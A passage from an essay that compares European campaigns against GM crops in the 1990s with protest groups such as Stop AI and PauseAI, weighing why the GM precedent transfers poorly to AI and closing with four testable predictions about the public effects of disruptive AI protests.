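European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops were in a position more like that of the AI groups. In the early 1990s GM crops were a promising new technology backed by rich companies. No disaster had shown that they were dangerous, and most people had given them little thought. By the end of the decade the European Union had effectively stopped approving new ones.

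Opposition rose very fast between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The first GM shipments reached Europe in 1996, during the mad cow disease scare, and Dolly the cloned sheep made headlines the following year. Neither had much to do with GM crops, but both made people nervous about what scientists and farmers were doing to food. Activists, often in small numbers, took advantage of the moment. They blocked ships, tore up test fields and, dressed as superheroes, occupied Monsanto's offices. Several national governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 the big British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products.

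This history is more hopeful for Stop AI than the M25 study. The activists won without huge crowds, a disaster or the agreement of scientists, most of whom came to regard approved GM food as no riskier to eat than other food. Their direct action also obstructed the crop trials themselves. Guarding a single British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that fall must have come from the politics, since there was little point in testing a crop nobody could sell.

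But the conditions that helped the GM campaign are mostly missing for AI:

- Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food, so they lost nothing by refusing it. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.
- A supermarket could drop GM ingredients and keep selling food. OpenAI can't drop AI.
- Green parties were in government in several countries and could act from inside. The AI groups have sympathetic politicians but no governing party.
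- One country could ban a crop on its own territory. A country that bans AI training may just move it elsewhere, and governments see AI as a contest with China in a way they never saw maize.
- A test field lies in the open, while frontier training takes place in guarded data centres a long way from the office doors that Stop AI blocks.

The GM case has the same weakness as much of the climate evidence. The scares, the press coverage and the protests came at once, so nobody can say how much the protests contributed. The case suggests that AI activists should have allies and a simple demand ready when the next alarming incident happens. It is much weaker evidence that blockades achieve anything when there has been no such incident.

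### Four predictions

The comparison with climate protest leads to some predictions that researchers could test fairly cheaply:

1. A nationally reported Stop AI blockade will raise support for PauseAI by less than one percentage point, as long as fewer than one person in five has heard of PauseAI. A survey of the same people before and after could refute this by finding a rise of two points or more linked to awareness of Stop AI. It would need several thousand participants and an invented group as a check.
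2. People who read a real news article about a disruptive AI protest will name AI as a top problem more often than people who read nothing, but will be no more worried about extinction. Vandeweerdt's team could repeat its test of 100 randomly chosen articles with stories about AI. No rise in salience, or a clear change in worry, would count against the prediction.
3. Blocking an AI company's door will cost activists less public support than blocking a road for the same demand. If people randomly assigned to read about one or the other disliked both equally, as Nylund's results suggest they might, then choosing a better target doesn't protect AI groups from a backlash.
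4. PauseAI will gain more volunteers in weeks with alarming AI news and no blockade than in weeks with a blockade and no alarming news. Its own weekly sign-up figures could settle this, provided there are enough weeks of each kind.
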